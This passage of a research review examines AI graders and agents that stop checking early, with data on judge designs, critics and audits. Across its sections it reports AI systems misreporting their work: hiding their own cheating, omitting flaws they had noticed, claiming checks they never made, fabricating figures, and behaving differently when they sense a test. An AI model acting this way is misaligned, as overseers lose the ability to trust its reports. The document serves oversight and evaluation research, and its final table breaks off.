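These follow-up questions work like informal closed checks. They show that the model could recognize the flaw, but not when it did. It may have noticed the flaw earlier and not reported it, or it may have looked properly only when asked, and only the second would be early stopping. The question can also make a model more suspicious. When Greenblatt once asked a model to look for issues, it took the request as a hint that there was one and kept asking where it was, although there wasn't any.

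Greenblatt is unsure how much these failures reflect misalignment and how much they reflect limited ability. The case for misalignment is stronger when an agent hides its own cheating than when a second model fails to mention it. Greenblatt guesses that the models have picked up habits that make their work look successful, without any deliberate plan to deceive.

An employee of an AI company replied to the post without disputing its particular observations, but thought it should have acknowledged that current models don't scheme against their overseers, for example, and generally admit mistakes when asked directly. Another commenter agreed, and argued that research on scheming should focus on measurement and monitoring because there is not yet much to fix. Greenblatt accepted much of this, including that models usually admit mistakes when asked, though this is of limited use to an overseer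 who doesn't know what to ask.

Greenblatt found partial remedies. In the worst cases, a mix of prompts and extra reviews solved about 80 percent of one problem and about half of another, but fitting them to each problem took human judgment. Reviewers also seemed to judge projects somewhat less well when the agents were already running regular reviews of their own. Work that agents have revised until it satisfies one reviewer may be more likely to get past the next.

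These are one person's impressions, supplemented by what other users told Greenblatt, with no log of what each reviewer opened. They are good evidence that capable reviewers can miss serious cheating, but weak evidence about why. The models have also changed since then. In April, Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on comparably demanding work, but expected similar problems to persist on work whose results even experts struggle to check.

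### What Anthropic has reported about laziness

Developers publish some evidence in system cards, which are reports on how a model was built and tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 describes agentic "laziness" as stopping work on a problem prematurely, giving incomplete answers or cutting corners. Anthropic trained Haiku with precise information about how much of its 200,000-token context window it had used, so it could learn to wrap up near the limit and keep reasoning when the limit was far off. Anthropic says this training and other measures were effective at limiting laziness, so it's unclear how much the training contributed on its own.

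Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a test of "lazy investigation", for which Anthropic wrote small, deliberately misleading programs. In one, a function silently caps a value that another part of the program passes to it. To predict the value, a model has to trace it through several files instead of guessing from the names. Opus 4.8 got every answer right, while the next-best model, Opus 4.7, was wrong 25 percent of the time.

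This test comes closest of Anthropic's tests to measuring early stopping, because the model has all the files and there are few of them. It isn't conclusive, because a model could open every file and still misread one.

### Noticing a flaw without reporting it

The Opus 4.8 card separately discusses the failure to mention important information. Early versions of Claude often left such information out because they hadn't noticed it. Anthropic says that newer models increasingly notice it but still leave it out.

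One test gives the model data with a few broken measurements and code that handles them badly, for example by counting each one as zero, which distorts the average. In the main failure Anthropic saw, a model noticed the questionable code but reported the resulting number anyway. Opus 4.5, one of the two models that Greenblatt used most, was especially prone to this. Opus 4.8 never reported a false number.

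The model has already done the check but doesn't report what it found, like a grader that notices a contradiction and passes the report anyway. This isn't early stopping, so a remedy has to change what the model reports.

In another test, Anthropic gave models the record of a coding session in which something had gone wrong, such as a failed test or a missing feature, and asked for a summary. Opus 4.8 left out important problems 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. These omissions are weaker evidence that a model noticed a problem and didn't report it, because a model can overlook a failed test if it reads the record carelessly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing a June 2026 system card, reports that the rate of dishonest code summaries was 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6.

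Anthropic warns that its diligence tests are simple and short, so they are less predictive of the long sessions where these failures are most likely. The perfect scores don't contradict Greenblatt's account, which is about older models on much longer tasks.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's analysis of the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card has little information about how this awareness changed the model's behavior. If a model checks more carefully when it suspects a test, its test scores overstate how careful it is in ordinary use.

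### Checks that were claimed but not made

The Opus 4.8 card also describes five failures that people flagged in a sample of about 5,600 real sessions. Anthropic chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

In one session, a user asked Claude to watch several proposed code changes and fix any failed tests until the changes were ready to merge. Claude repeatedly said it was watching them. But the agents it had started to do this exited after one round, and for a while its own checks read the wrong source and missed failures. The user found several problems that Claude should have reported. Claude wrote itself a rule about monitoring properly and then broke it several times. When the user finally asked whether it was really watching the changes, Claude said it was not.

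In another session, a researcher wanted to know which model had produced a set of transcripts. A helper agent couldn't find out and guessed Opus 4.7. Claude checked a few side facts, then stated the guess as fact and said it had "verified this myself". The right answer was Haiku 4.5. A count of checks would have made Claude look diligent, but none of them showed which model had produced the transcripts.

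The clearest case of early stopping involved an app's voice dictation. The user wanted the app to show which language was selected, but Claude left this out of one screen because it assumed that the screen had no language setting. When the user asked why, Claude looked at the code and found that the screen did have one. Checking took little effort, and Claude could have done it earlier.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews these examples and concludes that Claude could have done what it was asked but decided not to. That fits the dictation case well but the monitoring case less well, because there Claude seems to have assumed that an agent it had started was still running.

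Citing the Mythos 5.2 system card, Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that the model quit without running an experiment in 63 percent of research tests. These tests covered research rather than review, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether the model could have run a useful experiment.

### Complaints and comments from outside

Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions in April 2026. Laurenzo concluded that the tool had become "lazy", partly because it was cutting its reasoning short. Nolan reports that Anthropic later blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. This is stronger evidence than a single anecdote because it covers many sessions and the developer identified a likely cause, but it only concerns a coding agent at one company.

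Some false reports of finished work have little to do with early stopping, because more effort would not have completed the task. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that models' unreliability and tendency to cut corners undermine "model evaluation and oversight". He uses "laziness" broadly, to mean taking the easiest path despite instructions, including fabricating results and lying about it. The warning is plausible for AI graders, because developers use the same models to grade work as to do it. But no case in the article measures how often a grader stops early.

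### Judges that flagged too much

Some deployed judges have the opposite problem and raise too many false alarms. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM judges to look for failures such as unsafe replies to students, false claims and answers that break off. The judges don't block anything, but their flags determine which cases human analysts look at. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that over six months, the judges flagged about 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model failed to confirm 94 percent of those flags.

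The second model could have been wrong too, so the researchers also checked flags on 2,482 artificial test cases. Only 24 of 4,002 flags were correct, which is a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 0.6 percent. They then changed the judge models, rewrote the instructions so that only clear failures counted, and ran many of the judges up to five times on each case. After these changes, the judges raised 88 flags on the same cases, and 43 were correct, a precision of 49 percent.

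A judge that settles for "good enough" can raise false alarms as well as pass too much work, because it hasn't looked closely. False alarms are therefore not necessarily evidence against satisficing. In one incident, a vendor's update to the model behind a fact-checking judge cut the pass rate from 97 to 11 percent in a day, although the work had not become worse.

The original judges raised thousands of false alarms and also missed real failures. The revised judges raised 19 more correct flags on the same cases, so the original judges must have missed at least 19 failures, unless the two audits counted correct flags differently. Rohlfs and colleagues note that the first audit relied partly on fixed rules, while people checked every flag in the second.

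The stopping rule for repeated runs favors passing, because the system stops at the first run that passes a case and sends the case to the main queue only if every run fails it. Suppose a single run catches a certain kind of real failure 80 percent of the time, independently of the other runs. Five runs would all catch it only 33 percent of the time. Real runs tend to make the same mistakes, so the loss would probably be smaller, but the rule can only reduce the number of failures that a given judge catches.

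To guard against this, the researchers wrote 570 cases with severe and obvious failures, and the revised judges caught all of them. Rohlfs and colleagues say this test doesn't measure how many moderate or borderline failures the judges miss, or how many failures they miss in production. The researchers also used the 2,482 test cases to choose the changes, so the judges may do worse on new cases.

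### What approval and precision leave out

OpenAI's code reviewer shows that a reviewer can be useful even when no one knows how much it misses. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the model, which OpenAI trained to review proposed code changes with access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code. By October 2025, it was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI. More than 80 percent of reactions to its comments were positive, and people inside OpenAI changed their code after 52.7 percent of comments.

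Developers can only react to comments that the reviewer makes, so their reactions don't show when it overlooks a security hole. Precision also leaves out missed bugs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 code changes contain a serious bug. A reviewer that flags 40 changes and is right about 30 has a precision of 75 percent and misses 20 bugs. A reviewer that flags only 4 and is right about 3 has the same precision but misses 47.

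OpenAI deliberately accepted somewhat more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximize

P(correct) × C<sub>saved</sub> − C<sub>verify</sub> − P(incorrect) × C<sub>false</sub>

Here C<sub>saved</sub> is the cost that a correct comment avoids, C<sub>verify</sub> is the cost of checking the comment, and C<sub>false</sub> is the damage from a false alarm. If these are 10, 2 and 5, commenting on a suspected bug that is 60 percent likely to be real has an expected value of 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, so the reviewer should mention it. At 40 percent, the value is 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, and the reviewer should stay silent. A real bug missed this way results from the reviewer's threshold for commenting, though more checking might have made the reviewer certain enough to report it.

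OpenAI also tested the reviewer with different reasoning budgets on bugs that people had already confirmed. Even with a small budget, the reviewer caught many of the serious ones, and a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. Its performance fell faster as the budget shrank when a model had written the code. However, the confirmed bugs came from comments by an earlier AI reviewer, so the test could not count any bugs the earlier reviewer had missed, even if a larger budget let the new one find them.

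Developers' reactions aren't always right either. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing the reviewer's comments several times and realizing only after an hour of study that they were correct. Trębacz also said people had begun to rely on the reviewer and might take its approval to mean that code was safe. The same model writes and reviews code at OpenAI, so it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

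OpenAI has seen fewer accepted code changes that later need a bug fix, which is closer to a measure of missed errors. But other changes in how its engineers work could have contributed to the drop, and the figure leaves out undiscovered bugs.

A company could estimate what its reviewer misses by having people thoroughly check a random sample of the work it passed. Suppose the reviewer passes 900 changes, and people find serious bugs in 2 of the 100 they check. The best estimate is that 18 of the 900 have serious bugs, but a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 63. When bugs are rare, the sample has to be large, and the people checking it must not stop early too.

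## Interventions that raise verification effort

Under Krosnick's formula, survey designers can reduce satisficing by making the task easier or raising respondents' motivation, since they can do little about respondents' ability.

Shorter questionnaires and clearer questions reduce difficulty. Survey designers try to raise motivation by asking respondents to promise careful answers, warning those who speed, and paying for accuracy. In the six experiments on speeding, respondents slowed down and straightlined less after a warning. An attention check can also act as a warning, because people reason more systematically in later tasks after answering one.

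Some of these methods carry over to models better than others. A developer can split a grading task into smaller questions, as a survey designer can, and software can remind a model when it skips a check. The closest equivalent to a promise is an instruction in the prompt to check carefully. Payment has a clear counterpart only in training, where a developer can reward accurate verdicts. Describing rewards in the prompt had no detectable effect in Su's small experiment.

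### Instructions, reminders and second looks

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested several of these interventions in a comparison of 17 ways of getting a coding agent's work checked. They used seven models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench, which has command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which has real software bugs to fix. Left alone, the agents ran a recognizable check before the next edit or the end of the run after only 6.2 to 13.6 percent of the turns in which they edited something.

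The table shows how some of the methods changed the share of tasks solved, averaged over the seven models.

| Method | Terminal-Bench (points) | SWE-bench Verified (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction in the system prompt to run the work, not just reread it | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| The same instruction in the user's message | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| Automatic reminder after each edit | +3.5 | +3.6 |
| Request to reread all changes before finishing | +0.7 | +0.5 |
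| Message before finishing that the work has failed a check | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| Review by a separate critic (four designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

On Terminal-Bench, single models' results moved by anything from −10.7 to +19.0 points, so differences of a point or two between rows mean little.

Reminders changed the agents' behavior. In one version, the agents ran commands within two turns of at least 90 percent of the reminders. But the commands often tested the wrong thing. One agent confirmed that its document compiled but overlooked forbidden word substitutions, and another confirmed that a database query gave the right output but didn't check whether it was fast enough.

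The most revealing intervention was a message saying that a check had failed. The software sent it without running any check, the first time an agent tried to finish, so the message contained no information about the agent's work. The improvement must have come from the extra work that followed, which suggests that some agents had stopped too early. That work raised the cost by about half on SWE-bench Verified and by 60 to 76 percent on Terminal-Bench.

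The same trick would be risky with a grader. When nothing is wrong, a coding agent can recheck its work and leave it alone, but a grader working on the assumption that it missed a flaw may report one that isn't there. Greenblatt's model reacted in roughly this way, with repeated questions about where the issue was.

### Replacing one broad question with closed checks

A grader asked "is anything wrong?" can stop once the work seems fine, but a list of closed checks requires a verdict on each item. In the clinical study, separate verdicts on each fact detected omissions better than any single prompt did. In essay scoring, a separate call for each criterion roughly halved the halo effect.

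Checklists don't help everywhere. Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with other judges of recorded agent runs, including one that scores the whole run and one that derives up to six key points from the task and checks them. These two judges each make a single call, so the checklist adds little computation. On recordings from OSWorld, the checklist judge had a balanced accuracy of 78.2 percent, against 73.7 percent for the whole-run judge. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successful runs and on failed ones.

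On the hardest recordings in another benchmark, OSReward, the checklist judge had higher accuracy than the other judge (63.4 against 57.4 percent) but lower balanced accuracy (62.5 against 64.8 percent). It did better on the more common kind of run and worse on the rarer kind. A shift in its decision threshold would produce this pattern. The two judges also saw different screenshots, and only the checklist judge saw the agent's reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checklist.

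False alarms add up over a long checklist. If each check has a 2 percent chance of wrongly reporting a problem, and the errors are independent, sound work checked against 38 items will fail at least one check 54 percent of the time. VeriCUA accepted fewer successful runs when a task had more mandatory requirements. A developer therefore has to decide which items are serious enough to fail the work by themselves.

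A closed check also doesn't guarantee that the grader looks anything up. The grader of the ten-claim report could answer "yes" ten times after opening two sources.

### No pass without evidence

The separate critic that Zhang and colleagues tested may not count a requirement as met unless it has run a test that shows it. The critic was Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheaper model than most of the agents it reviewed, and it worked as follows:

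1. It starts with no memory of the agent's work. It receives the task, the agent's changes and access to the machine where the agent worked. In some versions it also gets a record of the run.
2. It lists every requirement and weights each from 1 to 3. It has to identify where a solution that looks right could still be wrong, and give that item the highest weight.
3. It tests each requirement by using the product as a user would. It works out the expected answer for itself instead of reusing the agent's method, and it repairs and repeats any test that crashes or gives an unclear result.
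4. It marks a requirement as met only if a test demonstrated it. If it can't run the deciding test, it reports the item as unverified.

The critic lists each requirement with the test it ran and the result. It is not allowed to alter the work. If it objects, the agent gets one chance to revise, and the software accepts the next version without another review.

In one task, an agent had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. The agent tested its pattern and declared it finished, but a critic tried a line in which the date came before the address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent fixed the pattern and passed the benchmark's tests. Without a critic, the same model ran 39 tests of its own and passed them all, but failed the benchmark.

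Review by a critic, including the agent's revisions, raised total cost by 13 to 25 percent on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Further review brought smaller gains. With one critic and one round, the agents solved 62.7 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Four rounds raised this to 66.1 percent. Four separate critics raised it to 65.8 percent and cost 19 percent less in total than four rounds.

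These figures measure the agents' work after revision, not how well the critic told sound work from flawed work. A critic that objected to everything could also raise them. The message about a failed check raised them even though nothing had been examined. On SWE-bench Verified, the best version of that message gained 6.2 points, almost as much as the best critic's 6.6, and the critic's advantage was mainly its lower cost. On Terminal-Bench, the best critic gained 9.5 points and the best message 6.0, so the critic's findings probably contributed to the gain.

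All four critic designs also had the same rule about evidence, so the coding results can't show how much the rule helped. The closest test used 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game. People compared each result made with a critic to one made without. When the critic had to look at the finished product on screen, the lead of the results made with a critic (wins minus losses) rose from 21.2 to 23.8 points in one design and from 13.2 to 21.6 in another.

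In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of their judge, SAURON, which grades a personal assistant's work against a list of criteria. One model investigates and proposes claims, for example that an account lookup returned $200. A separate step retrieves the original record and rejects the claim if the record shows $250. If a claim needs interpretation, another model call sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it.

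The system accepts a verdict only if claims that survived verification support it. If the budget runs out first, the criterion counts as unmet, so a judge can still stop early but can't produce a pass by doing so.

SAURON caught 97 percent of planted faults and raised false alarms on 2 percent of the matched clean versions, a d′ of about 3.9. On 2,586 criteria that people had labeled, it found 97 percent of the unmet ones, compared with 94 percent for Gandalf, the strongest rival judge. Its scores imply that it wrongly rejected just under 3 percent of the satisfied criteria, while Gandalf rejected 4 to 5 percent. SAURON therefore discriminated better, and it cost 23 percent less because it retrieved only short extracts of each record.

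Gandalf could not see the record of the assistant's actions, which explains part of the difference on the human-labeled criteria. But in the test with planted faults, rival judges did worse even when Sanayei and colleagues gave them the full record.

### Letting the judge explore and abstain

VeriCUA makes tens of tool calls per run. When it works from a recording, it makes up to four calls on each pass looking for evidence that the run succeeded, then at least four looking for evidence that it failed. The required second search keeps it from stopping at the first sign of success.

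The best test of exploration compares it with a script. For each task, the same model wrote one program to inspect the machine after the run, with full access but without exploring first. The table shows how often each method accepted successful and failed runs. VeriCUA's abstentions count as rejections, and d′ is calculated from the two rates.

| Environment | Method | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs accepted | d′ |
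|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | One script | 84.8% | 16.9% | 2.0 |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | VeriCUA | 87.9% | 7.7% | 2.6 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | One script | 78.1% | 25.9% | 1.4 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | VeriCUA | 71.3% | 13.9% | 1.6 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | One script | 72.5% | 21.7% | 1.4 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | VeriCUA | 60.0% | 5.4% | 1.9 |

VeriCUA was stricter than the script and better at telling successful runs from failed ones. It used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the script. The comparison isn't perfect, because VeriCUA could also consult the record of the run and the machine's earlier state. About 18 of its 28 apparent wrong acceptances on OSWorld were runs that the benchmark's official checker had wrongly marked as failures.

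VeriCUA abstained on 18 percent of AndroidWorld runs, 22 percent of OSWorld runs and 30 percent of ScienceBoard runs. Its decisions on the other runs were right 95.1, 88.7 and 91.6 percent of the time, respectively. Abstaining suits a developer who is selecting successful runs for training data and can discard the rest. It is less useful to a company that has to decide every case, because a person must then handle the cases VeriCUA leaves undecided.

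Many abstentions came from missing evidence. When Sun and colleagues limited VeriCUA to on-screen evidence in AndroidWorld, it decided only 45 percent of cases. With access to files and databases, it decided 82 percent. It wrongly accepted three failed runs out of 41 in both conditions.

The results for recordings are less favorable. On the full OSReward set, a judge that called the same model once was right 87.0 percent of the time, compared with 87.2 percent for VeriCUA. VeriCUA did better on the hard recordings (70.4 against 57.0 percent), although its lead in balanced accuracy was only 3 points. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 69.7 percent of the hard recordings correctly with a single call. VeriCUA used more than 345,000 tokens per recording, so for recorded runs a developer might do as well by paying for a better model.

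Repeating a shallow check hardly helped. A judge that scored each recording ten times got 58.5 percent of the hard ones right, compared with 57.4 percent when it scored them once.

### Moving checks into code

One way to guarantee a check is to have a program do it instead of the judge. A program applies every rule to every case, using almost no compute, and doesn't stop early unless someone wrote it to.

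*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a language model and a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions holds. The model breaks the user's request into simple facts, reads most of them from the agent's record, and translates the request into formal rules. The solver then combines the facts.

In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay that starts on March 15. The $750 total is within budget, but the dates don't match. The solver rejects the booking because every rule must hold. A judge that found the costs acceptable could have overlooked the one-day gap.

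Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6 percent over LLM judges on three benchmarks. In their detailed results, the gain over a plain judge was about 9 points on tests of whether agents met a user's constraints, 16 on tests of safe behavior and 28 on tests of whether agents had invented results. A judge that could write and run ordinary Python checks gained about 6 points on average, so more than a third of the improvement did not depend on formal logic.

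The reference labels came from a majority vote of three language models, one of which was also the judge in this comparison. The results therefore measure agreement with a panel of models, which could share mistakes that people would catch. They also don't separate missed problems from false alarms. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mostly to the language model, which sometimes misread the agent's record or left a requirement out of its list, so the solver couldn't check it.

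Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used code to monitor agents whose tools malfunctioned. In one case, a faulty tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct total was $48,750. Across 2,100 runs with such faults, the agents gave a correct answer 45.6 percent of the time and a wrong or unsupported one 17.3 percent of the time. In the remaining runs, they admitted failure or gave no result.

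An early version of the monitor asked a language model whether the agent's answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. Kaynar and colleagues explain that the model was judging correctness without any way to verify it. More reading would not have helped such a monitor, and vetoing so readily did a lot of harm.

The revised monitor first checks the answer with code. It extracts the main figures from the answer and vetoes it if none of them appears in any tool's output. If the answer contains no figure, it prompts the agent to restate the result. For sums, averages and counts, it recomputes the figure from the rows the agent retrieved. After these checks, a language model judges only whether the agent answered a different question from the one asked. The agent may revise its answer once after a veto.

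With this monitor, correct answers rose to 56.3 percent and fabricated ones fell to 10.8 percent. The final check adds at most one model call, but the monitor also supervises the agent during the run, so it made 6.4 calls per run on average. That supervision may account for part of the improvement. There is no reported figure for how often the new vetoes rejected correct answers, but some did because the code recomputed the wrong thing.

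When a tool returned part of a table, the monitor reduced fabricated answers only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. A sum over half the rows is correct for those rows, so the code detects no error. The agents repeated the call at most once in 91 percent of the runs where a tool returned partial or corrupted data.

Mechanical checks can also be accurate but catch too few errors to help. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested whether an LLM judge could tell if mathematical statements written for the proof checker Lean matched the ordinary-language originals. The judge was right 84.5 percent of the time. Adding evidence from Lean to its prompt left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.0 percent. The evidence was usually right when it flagged a statement, but it flagged only about 8 percent of the mismatched statements, and the judge had already caught most of those.

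### Deciding what code can check

Someone has to decide which requirements code can check. For example, a rule might require a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check whether a disclosure met the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. If the firm leaves both parts to code, the code will approve every on-time disclosure that mentions a conflict, and no one will have assessed whether the material conflicts were disclosed.

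In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether language models can sort requirements into those suitable for code and those needing judgment. Four models classified 832 conditions. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often disagreed on regulatory texts. The four models did not all agree on 65 percent of the conditions from the EU's AI Act.

They did worse on the rules of a deployed credit agent, where they tended to make the same mistake. Of the conditions that needed judgment, GPT-4o assigned 71 percent to code, compared with only 1 percent in the regulatory texts. One rule forbids the agent from setting the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The agent writes that field itself, so reading it can't confirm that the customer consented, although the field's name makes the check look like a simple lookup.

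Rhodes's remedy is to write the proposed check and test it. The check may read only fields that the agent can't write. Its result must change when someone changes the relevant facts and stay the same when someone rewords the record. On the credit agent's 73 conditions, this procedure sent 20 to code, three of them wrongly. Relying on the four models' unanimous vote sent 41 to code, seven wrongly. The error rates are about the same (15 and 17 percent), so on this small set the tests mainly reduced the number of conditions sent to code.

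### A stopping rule with a guarantee

The interventions so far give a grader more to do or better evidence, but they mostly leave open how much evidence is enough. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, offer a statistical rule for this. It uses the scores that a verifier (any model that rates an agent's progress) gives after each step of a run. After step t, it computes

M<sub>t</sub> = p<sub>0</sub>(S<sub>1</sub>, …, S<sub>t</sub>) ÷ p<sub>1</sub>(S<sub>1</sub>, …, S<sub>t</sub>)

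S<sub>1</sub> to S<sub>t</sub> are the scores so far, p<sub>0</sub> is their probability density for runs that end in failure, and p<sub>1</sub> is their density for runs that succeed. If M<sub>t</sub> is 4, these scores are four times as likely in a failing run. Nobody knows the two densities, so the method estimates M<sub>t</sub> from past runs:

M<sub>t</sub> ≈ (1 − g<sub>t</sub>)/g<sub>t</sub> × π/(1 − π)

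Here g<sub>t</sub> is the estimated chance of success given the scores so far, and π is the share of all runs that succeed. If 80 percent of runs succeed and the scores have lowered the estimate for this run to 50 percent, M<sub>t</sub> is 1 × 4 = 4.

The system flags a run as soon as M<sub>t</sub> exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it takes a sample of past successful runs, records the highest value of M<sub>t</sub> in each, and chooses a level that few of those values exceeded. Because the threshold is based on each run's highest value, the false-alarm limit holds even though the system checks M<sub>t</sub> after every step.

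The rule flags at most a fraction α of successful runs, with confidence 1 − δ. This guarantee requires at least ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α) successful runs in the sample. For α = 10 percent and 95 percent confidence, that is 29 runs, though a few hundred labeled runs worked well in practice. The calculations run on an ordinary laptop.

The results on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, show what the method adds. Sadhuka and colleagues set the false-alarm limit at 40 percent, and the d′ values are calculated from their rates.

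| Method | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag if the verifier's latest score falls below 0.4 | 84% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Same scores, with a threshold set on past runs | 36% | 12% | 0.8 |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% | 1.3 |

The first two methods use the verifier's scores one at a time and differ mainly in their threshold, so d′ hardly changes. E-valuator combines the whole sequence of scores, which improves discrimination even though the verifier does no extra checking.

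The guarantee covers only false alarms, so it sets no limit on the share of failing runs that get through, which was 22 percent in this example. If the verifier skims the work, its scores will predict success poorly, and the rule will catch few failures even though the false-alarm limit still holds. The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling past ones, which may stop being true after an update to the agent or the verifier.

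Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user can swap the roles of successful and failing runs to limit missed failures instead. The system would then approve a run only if its scores would be rare in a failing run. This is closer to what a satisficing grader needs, and is the opposite of MagicSchool's rule of passing a case at the first clean run. But the threshold would depend on a sample of known failures, which may be easier to catch than the ones a company has missed.

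### Comparing the interventions

The table shows whether each intervention mainly changes the grader's effort, the evidence it uses, or its threshold for a verdict. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| Intervention | Studied by | Mainly changes | Effect on discrimination | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verdict on each fact | Fox and colleagues | Effort | Paired discrimination on omissions 0.79, against 0.65 or less | 2.7% while catching 24.6% of omissions | One verdict for each of about 38 facts |
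| Critic that must run tests | Zhang and colleagues | Effort and evidence | Not measured; agents solved 3.9 to 9.5 points more tasks | Not reported | 0 to 25% more per task |
| Verdicts that need checked evidence | Sanayei and colleagues | Evidence | Caught 97% of unmet criteria, against 94% for the strongest rival | Just under 3%, against 4 to 5% | 23% less than the rival |
| Exploration with abstention | Sun and colleagues | Effort, evidence and threshold | d′ higher by 0.2 to 0.6 than a single script | 12 to 40% of successful runs not accepted | 2.4 times the script's tokens |
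| Simple facts combined by a solver | Zhou and colleagues | Use of evidence | Accuracy 16.6% higher, by labels from other models | Not reported | Not reported |
| Monitor that uses code first | Kaynar and colleagues | Evidence | Not measured; fabricated answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8% | Some, rate not reported | 6.4 model calls per run |
| Sequential test on scores | Sadhuka and colleagues | Threshold and use of earlier scores | d′ 1.3, against 0.7 for the raw scores | 31%, with a limit of 40% | A few hundred labeled runs |

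None of these experiments changes effort alone. For a grader that skips items, the best-supported remedy is probably to combine a separate verdict on each item with evidence checked by another process, because then a skipped item can't pass. Larger reasoning budgets helped some judges but not others, and they don't ensure that a judge uses the extra reasoning on the item that matters.

### When required evidence becomes a formality

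A grader can supply evidence for every item without letting it affect the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested judges that could answer that the evidence supported a claim, contradicted it, or did neither clearly. In one version, the judges first listed the evidence on each side. GPT-5.6 Terra still judged 27 claims to be supported or contradicted, and for 18 of them it had listed evidence against its verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so for 23 of 33.

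Evidence can also be real but irrelevant, as when a judge opens the right file but cites a line that has no bearing on the claim. The critic's instructions warn about tests that a wrong answer would also pass, such as checking that a program runs when the task is to produce a particular number, but the software can't enforce this warning.

Ordinary quality checks may not reveal the problem. The judges that Shah and colleagues tested did nearly as well as a simple lookup when they had a correct record of which documents were out of date. Their reliance on the record showed only after the researchers removed entries from it.

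A company could check whether a grader stops verifying too early by running surprise audits, which mix work with known answers into the grader's normal queue. Each audited item should have one deciding piece of evidence in a known place, and the easiest evidence to find should suggest the wrong answer. For example, an agent might report that it saved a file when the folder is empty. The queue also needs matching items in which the work is sound.

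The audit should score both the verdict and the evidence the grader cites. A grader that approves the work and cites only the summary has treated the requirement as a formality. If it cites the empty folder and still approves, it did the check but ignored the result.

A modest number of audits can reveal a large drop in care. Suppose a grader catches 90 percent of planted errors when it checks properly and 60 percent when it checks superficially. A company that plants 30 errors and flags the grader if it catches fewer than 24 will wrongly flag a careful grader about 3 percent of the time and miss a careless one about 2 percent of the time. If one item in 100 contains a planted error, this test requires 3,000 items.

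The audited items have to look like ordinary work so that the grader doesn't recognize the test. One way to make them is to change a single fact in real work that people have already reviewed thoroughly. The company also has to vary the kind of error and its location, especially when training the grader on the results.

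## Consequences for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means using limited human effort to supervise AI work that is too large or too hard to check directly. The problem arises even when a person could judge any single action given enough time, because they can't spend that long on each of thousands. This case is more ordinary than the one people often picture, in which an AI is so capable that nobody could understand its actions. A developer can afford a certain amount of checking for each action, and a better oversight method catches more flaws for the same money. Speed also matters, since an agent may have to wait for a verdict before it acts.

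Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are flawed and a person has time to check 50. Even if the person never makes a mistake, they will find only about 10 of the flawed ones. An AI grader can go through all 1,000, but how much this helps depends on how carefully it checks.

### What a shallow grader lets through

The table assumes that each grader wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound work. The miss rates come from the stopping model, and are 12 percent for the grader that makes six checks and 70 percent for the grader that makes one. With two graders, an output passes only if both accept it.

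| Grading | Flawed outputs accepted (of 200) | Sound outputs accepted (of 800) | Share of accepted work that is flawed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One grader that misses 12% | 24 | 760 | 3% |
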